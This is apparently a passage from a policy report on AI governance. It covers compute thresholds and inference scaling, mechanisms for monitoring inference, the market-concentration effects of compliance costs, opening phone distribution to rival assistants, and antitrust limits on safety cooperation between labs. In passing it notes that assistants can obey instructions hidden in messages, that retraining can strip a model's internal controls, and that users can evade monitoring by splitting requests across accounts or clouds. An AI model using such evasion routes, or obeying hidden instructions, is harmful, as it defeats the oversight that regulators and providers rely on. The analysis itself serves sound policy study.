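A user can ask a model for 50 answers and keep the best one, paying for 50 times as much inference with no increase in training compute. This works only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be tested and hard when it is a medical opinion. A model can also spend longer reasoning about a single answer, or work as an agent with tools and a memory.

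*Beyond Training* describes a case in which a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using more inference, through repeated sampling or longer reasoning. The first model would be at a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. The study also cites three ways to stay below a threshold that involve some training: improving a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model that is already trained. Extra inference needs no further training. A broader way of counting compute could cover some of the three training methods, but a regulator who wanted to count inference would have to look at how people use the model.

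Regulating inference would change whom the rules apply to. Training involves one developer and one large project, whereas inference may involve a developer, a cloud company that hosts the model, another company that builds a product on it, and the person who types the request. *Beyond Training* considers twenty mechanisms for watching, checking or restricting inference, fifteen of which already have some commercial version in use at a major provider.

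The rating given to fifteen of the twenty mechanisms means only that the underlying technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. One researcher made the ratings, and a second who checked seven of them agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. How well the mechanisms work also depends heavily on who is trying to get around them. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Someone who retrains a model can remove the controls inside it, though controls that the hosting company applies from outside can survive.

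Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training. A company that rents thousands of chips for three months is easy to identify, but inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many from software, and someone who wanted to hide could spread them over many accounts. A regulator who looked at individual requests would also be reading people's private questions, so monitoring inference is much more intrusive than monitoring a training run. Neither customer checks nor request monitoring would reach someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

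A threshold for inference could apply to the total inference that a company sells or gives away, or to the amount that a single customer buys. The total would identify roughly the same companies as a count of users, so it could serve a competition authority, although a user count is easier to explain. The amount per customer might interest a safety regulator, because it could reveal a customer who suddenly runs ten thousand agents at once, even if the company that supplies them is small.

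Rules on inference would probably give more responsibility to the large cloud companies, because they host so many models. They would have to decide which customers were suspicious, including some that compete with them. Besanson's concern about laboratories applies here, since a cloud company could slow down a rival's requests and give safety as the reason. Legislators could borrow a standard from the DMA, which lets a gatekeeper restrict access to protect the integrity of a device only if the measure is strictly necessary and proportionate and the gatekeeper can justify it.

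### Whether compute rules protect large companies

Critics say compute rules help the companies they regulate. Compliance costs don't depend much on a company's size, so they are a smaller burden for OpenAI than for a start-up, which may give up.

There is good evidence that regulation can make a market more concentrated. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the weeks after the EU began to enforce its data protection law, the GDPR, in 2018. Websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area that regulators examined most closely.

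However, the GDPR applied to almost everyone who handled personal data, while a compute threshold exempts most companies. How much the exemption helps depends on where the threshold is. At the rental prices given earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs between about $125 million and $520 million, so one of 10²⁵ costs between $12.5 million and $52 million. If compliance cost $2 million, an invented figure, it would add 0.4% to 1.6% to the cost of the larger run and 4% to 16% to the cost of the smaller one.

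The objection therefore has little force against California's threshold and some against Europe's. Its force against Europe's will grow as chips get cheaper and developers with smaller budgets reach 10²⁵. But the calculation overstates the burden, because the final run is only part of a developer's research spending, and a careful developer would pay for some of the evaluation and security anyway. Nobody seems to have measured what the thresholds cost the smaller companies that exceed them.

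The DMA's choice of trigger avoids most of this problem. According to the Commission's review, the law imposes no compliance costs on companies that aren't gatekeepers, and gatekeepers have complained loudly about their own. A compute threshold could come closer to this if it included a revenue test like California's, which gives new developers lighter duties until they earn money.

The critics are right that licences for large amounts of compute would go first to established firms, which have lawyers and a record of compliance. That is a reason to limit compute rules mostly to reporting and testing.

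### Whether opening distribution spreads dangerous abilities

Apple and Google object that access rules make people less safe, which is true of some risks but not others. A model that can help someone make a weapon can already do so through a website or an app, so letting it use the home button adds almost no risk. A distribution rule also doesn't require anyone to release a model's weights or train a more capable one. But it does let more assistants act for a person, which increases the risk that one obeys instructions hidden in a message.

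The small developer in the table is the hardest case. It could adapt an open-weight model, remove some of its safeguards, and ask for access to Android on the same terms as Gemini. No compute threshold would apply to it. Certification by Google or an independent certifier would be the main check before the developer's assistant could read people's data or operate their apps. It would be better for an organisation that doesn't sell an assistant to do this checking. A government could also tie the duty to access, requiring any company whose assistant can spend a user's money to pass a security test, however little compute it used and however few customers it has.

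Competition can also improve security by limiting the damage from a single flaw. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers make nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. If one assistant ran on 100 million phones, one flaw could expose all of them. If five assistants split those phones equally, a flaw in one would expose 20 million. The average phone might still be no safer, because any of the five products could have a flaw and newcomers may be less careful. Corrigan discusses national resilience in general and provides no measurements of assistants.

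Compute governance and competition policy may conflict more directly in cloud computing, though this has had less attention. Compute governance relies on cloud companies noticing when a customer uses enough chips for a very large training run. Competition authorities want customers to be able to move easily between clouds. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can divide the work among several, and software that makes moving easy would also make dividing easy. Training across distant sites is still technically awkward, and regulators could require providers to pool their records of large customers. But a competition authority would normally want to prevent Amazon, Microsoft and Google from agreeing to exchange information about their customers.

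The same difficulty affects laboratories that want to cooperate on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways they might do so, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a safety limit. To an American antitrust lawyer, an agreement to pause looks like competitors agreeing to restrict output. Anthropic has asked regulators to say what is allowed, and Felstead thinks fear of an antitrust case can discourage cooperation even where the company would win. He suggests legal protection for cooperation that benefits safety, and government guidance for doubtful cases.

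A compute threshold can remove part of this problem. When a law requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations to evaluate it and report serious incidents, the developers don't have to agree among themselves to do so, and none of them loses customers by being the only one that does. Felstead mentions the AI Act's duties for this reason. Such a law would cover a joint pause only if legislators included one, and then a government would decide to stop, not a group of competitors.
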